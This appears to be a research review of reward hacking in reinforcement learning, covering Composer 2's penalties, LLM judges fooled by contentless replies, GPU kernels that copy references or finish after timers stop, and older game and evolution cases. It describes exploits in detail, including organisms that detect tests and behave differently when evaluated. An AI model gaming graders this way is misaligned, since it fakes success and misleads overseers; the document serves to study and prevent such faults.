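| Average of all scored attempts, easy and hard | 0 | −0.8 | Increase |
| Average for the same task, with broken calls counted as 0 | −0.64 | −0.16 | Increase slowly |
| Average for the same task, without broken calls | −0.8 | 0 | No average change |

If the baseline covers all tasks, attempts on easy tasks score above it and attempts on hard tasks score below it, so broken calls become rarer on easy tasks and more common on hard ones. This matches Cursor's description of a model that breaks calls where it is likely to fail. As attempts on hard tasks disappear from the data, the average score rises from 0 towards 0.8, although the policy has not improved at any task. The few that remain then score 1.6 points below the baseline, so training discourages them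 more strongly.

In this simple model, the effect disappears if each task has its own baseline that excludes broken calls. A developer can compute such a baseline by generating several answers to the same prompt. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training in simulated coding tasks. Live users normally receive one answer to each request, so Cursor's real-time training probably needs some other baseline. A network that accurately predicts the average score on each task would also remove the effect, but an inaccurate one might not.

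Cursor's repair works with any of these baselines if a broken call gets the same penalty as a failure. The break-even probability is then zero, so an attempt with any chance of success has a higher expected reward than a broken call. With a smaller penalty, broken calls would still score better than attempts on some hard tasks.

Discarding samples can be a good idea when they would otherwise earn a high reward they don't deserve. *Steering RL Training* compares subtracting a penalty from outputs that a monitor has flagged as reward hacking with removing those outputs from the training update. With a perfectly accurate monitor, these interventions reduced reward hacking, and the resulting models did at least as well as one trained in an environment without the loophole. Composer's case was different because the broken calls should have been penalized, and discarding them removed that penalty.

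Answers that exceed a length limit raise the same problem. Some developers exclude them from training because the limit may have cut off a good answer. But a model often runs over the limit because it is stuck, and excluding the answer removes the penalty for failing. According to the Composer 2 report, Du and colleagues found that this practice made outputs grow too quickly, while other groups had mixed results. Cursor saw no benefit from it in small tests and kept the overlong answers in training.

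### Penalties for long answers

A penalty on length instead favors short outputs, and if it is too strong the model may learn to give up. Methods that divide scores by their standard deviation can make even a tiny penalty strong. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem all fail, and the length penalty subtracts 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004 points from their scores. After subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the shortest failure scores +1.34 and the longest −1.34. Without a length penalty, a single correct answer alongside three failures would score +1.73. So on problems the model never solves, training reinforces the shortest failure about three-quarters as strongly as it would a lone correct answer.

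Cursor avoids this division when training Composer 2. Its report explains that the division greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when all the attempts are equally correct or equally wrong.

Composer 2's length penalty also grows more slowly as the work gets longer:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ is a weighted total of the model's tokens, tool calls and turns, including tool output, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and take its time on hard ones. With $k = 1$ and $q = 2$, for example, the penalty is $x/(1+x)$, which is 0.5 at $x = 1$ and 0.91 at $x = 10$, and never reaches 1. If a solved task earned 10 points and a failure earned 0, attempting it would outscore doing nothing whenever the chance of success was above 10%, however long the work took. A penalty of 1 point per unit of $x$ would subtract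 10 points at $x = 10$, so even certain success would only break even.

Cursor does not publish its values of $k$ and $q$, and the penalty has an upper limit only if $q$ is greater than 1. The penalty at $x = 0$ is always zero, so the curve cannot remove the advantage of doing nothing, and the success reward has to be large enough to outweigh that advantage.

The Composer 2 report does not describe the model collapsing into short, useless answers. Cursor says the penalty led the model to adopt efficient habits, such as making several tool calls at once. But during training the model sometimes wrote long chains of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal. Cursor occasionally added new rewards to correct such habits.

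The report does not explain what caused either habit. Moving reasoning into comments would lower the length penalty if tokens in tool calls had a smaller weight than thinking tokens, but Cursor does not publish the weights. Using only the terminal might have avoided penalties attached to other tools. For example, Cursor penalizes the model for leaving to-do items unfinished, and a model that never creates a to-do list cannot incur that penalty.

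## Case reports: empty and trivial answers that graders accepted in training

A reward without penalties can still favour worthless output if the grader marks it correct. Researchers reported several such cases in 2025. In one, a language model judged answers to general questions, and in the others, an automatic test timed programs for graphics processors.

### A judge that accepted "Thought process:" as an answer

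Graders that follow fixed rules reject many correct answers because the same answer can be written in many ways. On VerifyBench, a test of graders, the rule-based program math-verify was right 67% of the time, while several language models scored above 90%. Some developers therefore show a second language model the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and ask whether the response is correct. The response gets 1 point for a yes and 0 for a no.

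*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and the training set had 30,000 questions. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the original model rose steeply. When tested on 5,000 new questions, the trained model answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with a sentence such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

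If that judge had graded genuine attempts accurately, the policy would have needed to solve more than 90% of the questions to earn more reward than it got by writing two words. The KL penalty, with a weight $\beta$ of 0.01, was too weak to prevent the collapse. If the original model stopped after "Thought Process:" once in a million responses, the penalty for always stopping there would be $0.01 \times \log 10^6 \approx 0.14$ points, while an accepted answer earned 1 (before Zhao and colleagues normalised the rewards).

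The researchers then tested ten responses with no content on twelve judges, using about 18,000 questions from five sets. The responses were a single space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The last column of the table shows how well each judge agreed with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

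| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | not measured |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
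| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | not measured |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM 32B (repaired) | 0.8% | 5.4% | 0.87 |
| Master-RM 7B (repaired) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

The judge from the collapsed run agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, but it accepted more than four times as many contentless responses. The agreement test used genuine attempts, so it could not detect this weakness. Acceptance rates also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a single space as the answer to 58% of the problems in MATH, a set of school competition problems, but to none of the questions in a mostly factual set. All these judges date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

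### Why the judges said yes

The general-purpose judges were not short of instructions. Their prompt told them to answer no if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous".

Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judge models solve the question, compare their own answer with the reference, and accept the response when those two match. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving the judge only the response and the reference answer. Qwen2.5 72B's acceptance rate fell from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic problems, and from 79% to 3% on MATH.

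But some judges probably just tend to accept responses, whether or not they have solved the problem. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the acceptance rate only fell from 62% to 50% when the judge could not see the question and so could not have solved it. Llama 3 8B accepted 82% of contentless responses to problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and a model of that size could not plausibly solve so many.

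Asking the judge to reason first had mixed effects. Zhao and colleagues let four judges think step by step and took the majority verdict of five tries. Llama 3 8B's acceptance rate on the AIME problems dropped to about 8%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rate on GSM8K rose from 13% to 88%. If the judge's own solution does cause the false approvals, extra reasoning could lead to more of them by giving a weak judge the chance to find the right answer.

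Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting contentless responses either. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were little better than chance. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted few contentless responses and showed good agreement, but acceptance rates rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

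### Repairing the judge

To build a more robust judge, Zhao and colleagues started with an existing set of 160,000 graded answers. They picked 20,000 of its questions, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A typical example consists only of a statement that "we need to find the mode, median, and average." They then trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data to produce the Master-RM judges in the table. None of the ten test responses appeared among the new examples, so the judges had learned more than to reject specific phrases.

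Most of the improvement probably came from the original 160,000 answers. Multi-sub RM, which other researchers had trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model on that data alone, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The untrained model also had a different prompt, which may account for part of the gap. The extra examples helped most in the worst case, where they cut the rate from 11.5% to 2.9%, but hardly changed the agreement with people.

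Zhao and colleagues do not report repeating the collapsed run with a repaired judge. That would test the judge harder, because a policy in training tries many thousands of responses and becomes more likely to repeat any that the judge accepts. New strings that fool GPT-4o, at least, were easy to find. The researchers searched 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to the known openers, and GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." on half the GSM8K problems. They also suggest studying phrases that normally end a solution, such as remarks about checking the result, which their new examples do not cover.

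### Kernels that borrowed the reference answer

A GPU kernel is a small program that carries out one calculation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. In each of KernelBench's 250 tasks, a model is given a calculation written in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has to write a faster version, usually in Nvidia's CUDA language. The grader checks that both versions give the same numbers and compares their running times. A model can score well without writing a useful kernel if the right numbers come from somewhere else or if the measured time leaves out some of the work.

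Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models on 180 of these tasks with the score

$$S = 0.3 + \frac{T_{\text{PyTorch}}}{T_{\text{kernel}}}$$

for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one. Their early experiments used small models, such as one with 7 billion parameters. These often copied the PyTorch code into their answers, inherited it from the reference program, or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on PyTorch when it failed. The numbers matched because PyTorch had produced both sets. A copy runs at the speed of the original, so it scores $0.3 + 1 = 1.3$.

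Honest work scored far less than copying the reference. The group later switched to a stronger model, QwQ-32B. Before training, it produced a correct kernel in 11% of its runs on the test tasks, with eight tries per run, and its average speed was 0.08 times PyTorch's, counting failures as zero. The best kernel in each run therefore scored about $0.3 \times 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.11$ on average. After training, the figures were 46% and 0.40, for an average score of about 0.54. The trained model, Kevin, would have more than doubled that average by copying the reference, if the grader had still allowed it.

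Baronio and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation made the problem worse. They sampled 16 responses to each task. If one copies PyTorch and the other 15 fail, the copy's normalised score is $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.9$. If eight of the others were correct and as fast as the copy, its score would be 0.88. Copies were therefore reinforced most strongly on the tasks the model could not otherwise solve.

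The stronger model still took shortcuts. Some tasks require the model to merge a chain of operations into one kernel. It merged only simple steps, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and left the compute-heavy convolution to PyTorch. The researchers responded by adding text checks that give zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's ready-made operations, an error-catching fallback, or the keyword their models used when inheriting the reference. They had also tried giving partial reward for code that compiled or ran, but the model over-optimised for these steps and produced kernels that compiled but were not necessarily correct.

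Another fault was in KernelBench's own test program. It ran the PyTorch version first, and the new kernel then received the same block of memory for its output. That memory still held the correct answer, so a kernel that computed only part of the result passed the comparison. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel before the PyTorch version. They do not report how much any of these faults inflated the measured speed.

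### Kernels that finished after the clock stopped

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *CUDA-L1*, used the measured speed-up as the reward when training the language model DeepSeek-V3 on all 250 tasks. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, and KernelBench's timer watched only the main one:

```
start.record(main_stream)
model(inputs)              # puts the work on a second stream
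end.record(main_stream)    # does not wait for the second stream
```

In an early version of the project, 82 of the 250 generated programs moved work to an extra stream, which the timer did not wait for. The average speed-up across all 250 appeared to be 18-fold. If the other 168 averaged the 3.12-fold speed-up that the paper now reports, these 82 must have appeared to average about 48-fold. Li and colleagues write that changing the prompt was not enough to stop this. Their corrected timer waits for every stream to finish.

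Users on GitHub also discovered that the program returned an object that looked like a finished result but only stored the inputs. The multiplication took place after the timer had stopped, when the grader compared the numbers. The grader now checks that the output is an ordinary block of numbers with memory already allocated to it.

Other programs saved earlier results and reused them when a new input arrived at the same memory address. These results were for different inputs and should have failed the comparison, but a few fell within the permitted error. Some programs reduced the size of the problem, for instance by processing a smaller batch.

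Li and colleagues first reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449. In their revised results, the average is 3.12, the median 1.42 and the maximum 120. They do not say how much each correction contributed to the drop.

They had tried hard to time programs accurately, running each candidate for 30 minutes, often for tens of thousands of rounds, on a GPU that no other job was using. They also tested correctness on 1,000 random inputs, where earlier work had used five. These precautions reduce random error, but they do not help when the timer leaves out part of the work. They measured any speed-up above threefold again on a second GPU, but a program that does work outside the timed section will do so on both.

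Li and colleagues also added a second language model that inspects the code after a sudden jump in reward and compares it with the three most similar known exploits. They limited each normalised reward to between −1.5 and 1.5. They justify this number by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already a good result, but the formula applies the limit after normalisation, so it caps rewards at 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. In the earlier example of one copy among 15 failures, the limit would reduce the copy's score from 3.9 to 1.5, but the copy would still be the only response that training reinforces.

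### The same exploits without training

A search for high-scoring programs can exploit a faulty grader even when no model is learning. Sakana AI built a system that asks several language models for kernels and tests the results, without training the models. Before asking for more, it shows them up to five earlier successes, ordered from slowest to fastest. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran it on 200 KernelBench tasks and found an average speed-up of 3.13 times, well above Kevin's. When they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some of the kernels that exploited these flaws had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times.

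These kernels left out operations, stored answers for particular inputs, or relied on specific values of the network's weights. They passed because KernelBench tests each task on inputs of a single size, and on some tasks the output hardly varies or is tiny. If every correct output is around 0.001 and the grader allows errors of 0.01, a kernel that returns only zeros passes.

A program can leave out operations without cheating. If a task computes a large product and then multiplies it by zero, a program that returns zero immediately is correct, and a good engineer would write the same thing. The speed-up then reflects a badly chosen task, which may be why Lange and colleagues excluded whole tasks rather than just individual kernels. The 1.49 figure is therefore an average over the remaining tasks, not a corrected speed-up for all 200.

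Their own benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights and measures its running time in more than one way. They also tuned the prompts of existing language models to spot faulty kernels before the hardware test. These models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the kind of error, so they can save computing time but cannot replace the test.

Sakana had published an archive of about 30,000 kernels from an earlier version of the system, and other researchers have since treated its "correct" labels with caution. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares new kernels with the archive on 59 problems. For each problem, a reviewing step starts with the fastest archived kernel labelled correct. If that kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch, the step rejects it and tries the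 next fastest. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) attributes the Sakana failure to a missing test. The kernels were implicitly presented as working for every permitted input size, but nobody had held back some sizes to check this.

### What the graders mistook for work

These faults can be described as the grader checking for signs of failure and treating their absence as success. The kernel that returns zeros passes because its error is within the comparison's tolerance. In ordinary coding tasks, some programs have likewise earned a reward by exiting before the tests could fail them.

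Most of the other cases fit less well. The language-model judges had instructions to look for a matching final answer and to reject incomplete work. The kernel grader required hundreds or thousands of correct numbers, and the programs that copied PyTorch supplied them.

In these cases the grader found a correct answer that the submission had not produced. PyTorch computed the answers for the copied programs, and the partial kernels got credit for answers the reference run had left in memory. If Zhao and colleagues are right about large judges, the judge supplied the answers to the mathematics problems. Banning PyTorch's operations, running the new kernel first and hiding the question from the judge all worked, and each removes a source of the right answer other than the submission. Adding more test inputs would not have caught the copied programs, since PyTorch computes the right answers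 for those inputs too.

Neither description covers the programs that escaped the timer, many of which may have done the whole calculation correctly themselves. The grader stopped the clock before it checked the result, so a program could finish calculating in between and pass both checks without being any faster. To catch this, the designer has to make sure that the result already exists when the clock stops.

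## The record from games, robots and evolved programs

Researchers who trained game players and simulated robots found that rewards could favour worthless behaviour long before anyone trained language models with reinforcement learning. The best-known cases date from 1994 to 2019 and involve systems that were tiny by present standards. Many of these systems learned by artificial evolution, in which a program scores a set of candidates, keeps the best, makes altered copies and repeats. The score, called fitness, acts as a reward and can have the same faults.

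### Two collections

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) is a self-described "greatest hits" collection of 32 stories from researchers who study evolution inside computers. The stories were chosen from 90 submissions to a call on the field's mailing lists. The people behind each chosen submission became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand, although some describe work from the 1990s. About half of the paper covers valid but unexpected solutions and parallels with biology, and only about half a dozen of the stories involve a degenerate output.

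The other collection is Victoria Krakovna's list of specification gaming examples. She started it in April 2018 with 30 cases taken from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others. Anyone can submit a case through a form, and she decides whether it fits the definition. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of her spreadsheet, has 62 cases, and all but one of the dated ones are from 2019 or earlier. *Goal Misgeneralisation* is a later copy of the same list, despite its title, and has 69 cases. It omits two of the earlier cases and adds nine, mostly about chatbots and other generative models.

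In roughly 28 of the 62 cases, the winning output does none of the intended work, though another reader could easily count a few more or fewer. In most of the others, it does the task in an unwanted way. For example, a four-legged robot that had to walk with a ball on its back wedged the ball into a leg joint and walked on. The two collections overlap, since 14 of the 62 cases cite Lehman and colleagues and three others appear in both.

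The sources for the cases vary in quality. Research papers include Randløv and Alstrøm's *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), *Trial without Error* (2017) and *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017). OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is a blog post about a boat race. ChinAI's newsletter issue *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* summarises a Chinese news article about wolves that ran into boulders, a story that spread through Chinese social media. The table lists fifteen cases by fault, with the original source of each where the collections give one.

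| Case | Reward as written | Output that won | Fault | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution game | Energy keeps a creature alive | Suffocate and gain energy | Possibly a sign error | Schumacher, 2018, developer's blog |
| Bicycle | Bonus for approaching the goal, no charge for moving away | Ride in loops | Exploitable bonus | Randløv and Alstrøm, paper |
| Boat race | Points for hitting targets | Circle three targets that reappear | Exploitable bonus | OpenAI, blog post |
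| Road Runner | Game score | Die to replay part of Level 1 | Exploitable bonus | *Trial without Error*, paper |
| Q*bert | Game score | Jump off the platform with an enemy, repeatedly | Exploitable bonus | Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2018, paper |
| Lego stacking | Height of the red block's underside | Turn the block over | Exploitable bonus | *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, paper |
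| Virtual creatures | Average ground speed | Grow tall and fall over | Exploitable bonus | Sims, 1994, paper |
| Tetris | Game score | Pause for ever | Exploitable penalty | Murphy, 2013, paper |
| Wolves and sheep | +10 per sheep, −1 for a boulder, −0.1 per second | Run into a boulder | Exploitable penalty | Designer's video, summarised in ChinAI |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Bonus for speed, penalty for pressing the bumpers | Drive backwards, where there are no bumpers | Exploitable penalty | Custard Smingleigh, tweet |
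| Program repair, time limit | Tests passed, with a cap on processor time | Sleep for ever | Exploitable penalty | Lehman and colleagues, paper |
| Program repair, sorting | Output must be in order | Return an empty list | Lenient grader | Weimer, 2013, paper |
| Program repair, files | Output must match stored answers | Delete the stored answers | Lenient grader | Weimer, 2013, paper |
| Aircraft braking | Low force on aircraft and pilot | Force so large that it was recorded as zero | Lenient grader | Feldt, 1998, paper |
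| Robot hand | Approval from a person watching | Hover between the camera and the object | Lenient grader | Christiano and colleagues, 2017, paper |

When a score has only one term, the distinction between an exploitable bonus and a lenient grader is partly subjective, so the virtual creatures could fit either category.

### Why sign errors are nearly missing

The only clear sign error in either copy of Krakovna's list involves OpenAI's 2019 language model. The closest case from a game is Schumacher's, who wrote that he had to remove "a survival strategy where creatures could gain energy by suffocating themselves". A wrong sign could explain this, for example if the program stored a shortage of oxygen as a negative number and then subtracted it from the creature's energy, but the bug may have had another cause.

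Sign errors are probably more common in games than the lists suggest, because their effects are unremarkable. Many game scores start at zero and never fall. If a programmer flips the sign of such a score, the best possible return is zero, which the agent can get by standing still. If the reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, flipping the sign teaches the agent to lose. In both cases the agent looks as if it has not learned anything yet, and the programmer fixes the sign without telling anyone. Lehman and colleagues write that bugs in their field are usually fixed without being reported, though people share the amusing ones by word of mouth.

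### Bonuses for going nowhere

CoastRunners is a video game in which boats race around a course. It gives points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race and used the score as the reward. The trained boat circled in a lagoon, timing its turns to hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but OpenAI reports that it scored 20% more on average than human players.

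OpenAI doesn't give the points or times, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose a race takes two minutes and passes 40 targets worth 25 points each, for a total of 1,000 points. A circle through three targets takes 7.5 seconds and earns 75 points. Sixteen circles fit into two minutes and earn 1,200 points, 20% more than the race, which matches the reported difference.

A bonus for finishing, say 300 points, would raise the score for racing to 1,300, but it wouldn't stop the circling if the game allowed four minutes. The boat could circle for the first two minutes and race for the last two, which would earn 2,500. The designer could instead use a time penalty, but it would have to exceed the 10 points per second that circling earns, so it would take more than 1,200 points from a two-minute race. It would be simpler to count each target only once, which would limit the lagoon to 75 points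 in total.

OpenAI's other proposed remedies were learning from human demonstrations, occasional human feedback, and training on many similar games so that the system learns what racing games are for. OpenAI acknowledged that these could fail too. The robot hand in the table, for example, got its reward from human feedback. It moved between the camera and the object, which made it appear to have grasped the object, and the evaluator approved.

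The bicycle is an older case of the same fault. Suppose it earns 0.1 points for each metre it moves toward the goal, and it rides in loops between 10 and 30 metres from the goal. It then earns 2 points on the inward half of each loop and loses nothing on the outward half. The lists describe the bicycle as circling the goal, but a circle centred on the goal would keep a constant distance and earn nothing, so the loops must have been off-centre. Randløv and Alstrøm report that they solved the whole task, balancing and steering to the goal, so they presumably corrected this reward.

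In Road Runner, a game in which a bird flees from a coyote, losing a life at the right moment sends the player back to repeat part of Level 1. Level 2 takes a long time to master, so a learning agent at first scores more by dying and repeating Level 1, which can keep it from getting the practice it needs on Level 2. *Trial without Error* describes this as a local optimum in which no human player would get stuck. The researchers counted every death on Level 1 as a catastrophe and trained a second network, the Blocker, to prevent these deaths. Preventing every death proved hard to guarantee, because random exploration can lead the agent to ways of dying unlike any in the Blocker's training examples.

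In the Lego case, the robot was supposed to put a red block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. If the two blocks are equally tall, stacking them raises the underside by one block, and so does turning the red block upside down on the table, apart from the studs. Both actions therefore earned the same reward, and turning a block over is easier.

Sims scored virtual creatures on their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would use limbs or wriggle like snakes, but they evolved into tall, rigid bodies that toppled over. A hypothetical uniform tower 20 metres high that falls flat without slipping moves its centre of mass 10 metres sideways, averaging 1 metre per second. A creature just beginning to crawl would be slower. Sims fixed the scoring by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

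Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally it produced a tall tower that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first. As the foot swung upwards, the creature scored nearly ten times as much as the earlier jumps.

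### Penalties that were cheaper than trying

The wolves are the only case in the table with a complete published set of rewards. A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 0.1 points each second, and lost 1 point for running into a boulder, which also killed it. After 20,000 rounds of training, the designers noticed that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the boulder.

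ChinAI reports these rewards, but the times are illustrative. Suppose the boulder is 2 seconds away, a successful chase takes 20 seconds, and a failed one ends at a 30-second limit.

| What the wolf does | Return |
|---|---|
| Runs into the boulder | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 |
| Catches the sheep | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| Chases and fails | −3 |

The wolf scores 8 points for a successful chase, −3 for a failed one and −1.2 for hitting the boulder. If it catches the sheep with probability $p$, chasing has the higher expected score when $8p - 3(1-p) > -1.2$, so $p$ must be above about 16%. With a limit of 60 seconds, a failed chase loses 6 points and the threshold rises to 34%. A new wolf that succeeds 5% of the time averages −2.45 by chasing even when a failed chase loses only 3 points, so it scores higher by hitting the boulder and dying.

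Some readers of the Chinese article blamed the rewards, but Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the wolves had not trained for long enough. After more training, they did learn to catch sheep. Both explanations are consistent with the arithmetic. Hitting the boulder scored better than chasing sheep only while the wolf was a poor hunter, so a wolf that kept chasing often enough to improve could reach the point where chasing scored better. A boulder penalty above 2.8 points would have removed the problem from the start, because the wolf would then have lost more points by dying than by failing to catch a sheep in a 30-second chase.

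An agent that runs into the boulder ends the episode to escape a penalty that grows over time. PlayFun, a program that plays old Nintendo games, did the reverse in Tetris. When it was about to lose, it paused the game and never resumed, so it never lost. A small penalty per second would have lowered the score for an endless pause, as long as the clock kept running during the pause.

The users of GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolution, capped the processor time that a candidate program could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which stayed under the cap because a sleeping program uses no processor time. A cap on elapsed time would have stopped them.

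### Tests that an empty list can pass

GenProg's fitness is the number of tests that a candidate passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. A check of this kind might look like this:

```
def in_order(output):
    for i in range(len(output) - 1):
        if output[i] > output[i + 1]:
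            return False
    return True
```

An empty list has no neighbouring pairs to compare, so the function returns `True`. Suppose there are ten tests. The faulty program passes seven, a half-finished repair passes eight, and a program that returns an empty list passes all ten. A perfect repair also passes all ten, so it only ties with the empty-list program, and it is much harder to find. The function doesn't check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

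Another experiment with GenProg compared each program's output with a stored correct answer, but this test failed as well. After several generations, many programs suddenly received perfect scores, although they were still plainly broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one candidate had deleted the files with the correct answers, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing. Every other candidate then scored perfectly too, so the scores could no longer be used to select better programs. GenProg's users eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness functions and forbidding certain behaviour.

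Feldt evolved software to control the cable that stops a plane landing on an aircraft carrier, and rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. Some exploited a fault in the simulator by creating forces too large for the computer to store, which made the stored number roll over to zero. For example, with a 16-bit counter, which runs from 0 to 65,535, a force of 65,535 units would get the worst possible score, but a force of 65,536 would be recorded as zero and get the best.

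Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test's inputs and passed by not copying themselves while it ran.

When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the normal ones, the organisms began performing the speed-up tasks at random. If an organism performs them with probability $q$, it survives the test with probability $1-q$ and afterwards gets the benefit a fraction $q$ of the time. The product $q(1-q)$ is greatest when $q$ is one half, the figure Lehman and colleagues use in their example. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line during the experiment itself.

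### How reliable the record is

Eleven of the fifteen cases in the table are documented in a research paper. The other four, which are the evolution game, the boat race, the wolves and the vacuum cleaner, are documented in a blog post, a video or a tweet. In the whole list of 62, at least a dozen cases rest on such informal sources, including a comment on the forum Hacker News. Links to code are rare. One case that has such a link, but isn't among the fifteen, began as a bug report on OpenAI's public Gym software. A robot arm that should have pushed a block to a target instead moved the table under the block.

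Some of the stories have also changed in retelling. *Specification Gaming Examples* says the Road Runner player dies "to avoid losing in level 2", but *Trial without Error* attributes the behavior to the extra points from Level 1 and cites earlier work for the discovery. For Q*bert, the same copy of the list describes an exploit of the game's rules, in which the player earns an extra life each time it lures an enemy over the edge. Lehman and colleagues, including Chrabaszcz, instead describe a bug in which the game fails to count the fall as a lost life.

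*Goal Misgeneralisation* mistakenly describes a different simulation in its entry for the suffocating creatures, one in which creatures lived by eating their own offspring. But it corrects an attribution in the earlier copy, which credits Ng and colleagues with a football robot that vibrated against the ball to collect a bonus for touching it. *Goal Misgeneralisation* instead names two other researchers, whose work Ng and colleagues cite.

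Errors like these affect the details more than the basic claim that such rewards can favour worthless outputs. The larger problem is that nobody counted the ordinary runs. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories for being surprising, and Krakovna accepts only clear hacks, so neither collection can show how often a reward goes wrong. Lehman and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the intended and the actual goal is probably the most common surprise in their field, but that doesn't establish how common it is across all experiments. They also note that GenProg often works as intended.

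Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight makes a surprise look more predictable than it was. Some mistakes were easier to fix than others. Sims needed one change to stop his creatures from falling over, while the first fixes by Krcah and Ofria only led to new exploits. When physicists asked for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the evolved solution had all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, got another physically impossible solution, and ended the collaboration.

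About 25 of the 62 cases come from evolutionary search, which may find rare exploits more readily than reinforcement learning does. A candidate that finds an exploit once gets the top score and is copied into the next generation, but policy-gradient training barely reinforces such rare outputs. The evolved cases are therefore better evidence of which exploits a faulty score allows than of how quickly a trained policy will find them, except when the exploit is easy to produce, such as an empty list or a fall.

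## Audits of reward functions and graders before any training

A designer can find many of these faults without training anything, by writing down a few outputs whose ranking nobody would dispute, scoring each one with the reward, and checking that the scores give the same ranking. For example, the earlier coding reward pays 5 points for a solved task and subtracts 1 for each error. A clean, working program scores 5, an almost working program with two errors scores −2, and an empty file scores 0. Most programmers would prefer the almost working program to the empty file, but the reward ranks the empty file higher, so it fails the test.

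The best outputs to try first are the ones that take no skill to produce, such as an empty answer, an immediate exit, a crash, or a page that lists every possible answer.

### Rewards for self-driving cars

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. They proposed eight checks for reward functions. Failing any of the first four shows a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is only a warning. Most of the rewards failed the first three.

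One check compares the returns for a car that arrives safely, a car that drives well until it crashes halfway, and a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues assume that anyone responsible for a car would rather leave it parked than send it to a certain collision. They could estimate these returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than the parked car. The table shows five of the nine.

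| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| CARLA, a city simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Driving round a roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving with a route planner | 174.8 | −3,711 | 549.6 |

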